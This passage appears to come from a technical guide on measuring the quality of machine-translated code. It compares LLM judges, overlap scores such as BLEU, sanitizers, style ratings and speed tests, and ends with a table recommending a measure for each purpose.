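An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), asking GPT-4o to compare behaviours raised its accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4% to 85.4%. Asking it to reflect in two phases raised accuracy to 72.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 63.7% to 48.3% on another dataset. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also finds that LLM judgements of code vary with the model, the task format and the prompt.

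An evaluator can test a judge the same way as a harness, with planted errors and with pairs of programs that are written differently but behave the same. This is especially important when the code can't run, because the judge may be weak in those cases. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) reports that language models often lack knowledge of CICS, which makes their judgments of programs that use it less reliable. The paper treats judges as a way to get an overall view of quality and describes running tests as the leading technique.

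### Readability and idiomatic style

A translation can produce the same output as the source program on every input and still be hard to maintain, for example because it is Java code that keeps the structure of a COBOL program. Overlap with a reference translation could measure style only if the reference were well written and there were few other good ways to write the program.

The available evidence suggests that overlap is a poor measure of style. Wang and colleagues' raters scored readability and idiomatic usage before giving each translation an overall rating, and BLEU's correlation with the overall rating was only 0.28. The published correlations don't include a separate result for style.

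Programmers who know the target language can rate style, preferably without knowing which translator wrote the code. A linter, a tool that checks code against a set of rules, can find some common problems with little effort. A language-model judge can also help, but it should score style and behaviour separately. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) gives a scale for Java-to-COBOL translation that combines the two. A translation that works but is verbose or awkward gets 75 to 89 out of 100, while one with minor errors gets 50 to 74. An average of 80 could mean that every translation works but is awkward, or that two-thirds are excellent and score 95 while the rest contain errors and score 50.

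### Memory safety

A C++ translation that uses `<=` instead of `<` in a loop may read one element past the end of an array. If the program ignores the extra value, its output can still be correct. In a long function, this one-token change would barely lower the BLEU score. AddressSanitizer can usually detect the error when a test reaches it, even if the output is correct.

For translations into Rust, an evaluator can also measure how much code is inside `unsafe` blocks, which allow operations that the compiler can't check for memory safety. This shows how much code needs closer review, but not whether that code is faulty.

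Security involves more than memory safety. A language model's explanation of why a program is secure can be plausible without proving that it is. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in translated code, used a language-model judge to help researchers review disputed cases, but the researchers made the final decision.

### Speed

This Python function keeps the items that appear in a list of codes:

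```python
def keep(items, codes):
    allowed = set(codes)
    return [x for x in items if x in allowed]
```

If a candidate uses a `list` instead of a `set`, it returns the same result for ordinary numbers and text, but Python searches the list from the beginning for every item. With 100,000 items and 100,000 codes, that takes up to 10 billion comparisons, while the set needs about 100,000 quick lookups.

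The slow version has a BLEU score of 0.894 against the fast one, and its syntax-tree score is perfect. A candidate that keeps the set but calls it `valid` instead of `allowed` scores only 0.821, although it's as fast as the reference. An overlap score is therefore a poor measure of speed.

To measure speed, an evaluator should run the source program and the candidate several times on the same large inputs and compare the typical times. Small inputs can hide a slowdown, since both versions of `keep` finish almost immediately on ten items. The comparison should also allow for the difference in speed between the languages, because a good Python translation of a C++ program will often be slower than the original.

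### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Find faulty translations when the source program runs | Differential testing on new inputs, with planted errors to test the harness |
| Check a small, critical function for all inputs | Symbolic execution or an equivalence proof |
| Compare two translators | Share of translations that match the source program, on the same functions and with a margin of error |
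| Track a weak translator during development | Compile rate and average share of inputs matched, over many functions |
| Check a translation when only old records survive | Tests based on recorded inputs and outputs |
| Check a program whose external services are missing | Differential testing with the same stand-in services for both programs |
| Review code that can't run and has no records | Symbolic execution or proof if the tools support the language; otherwise expert review, helped by a judge tested on planted errors |
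| Rank translators on paired functions that can't run alone | The project's own tests if possible; otherwise CodeBLEU, and only to identify very bad translators |
| Estimate repair work | Time spent, or changes between the candidate and its repaired version |
| See how much a translator's output changed after an update | BLEU or edit similarity between the old and new output |
| Assess readability and idiomatic style | Blind ratings by programmers, with a linter for common problems |
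| Assess memory safety | Sanitizers, a count of `unsafe` code in Rust, and expert review |
| Assess speed | Repeated timing of both programs on the same large inputs |
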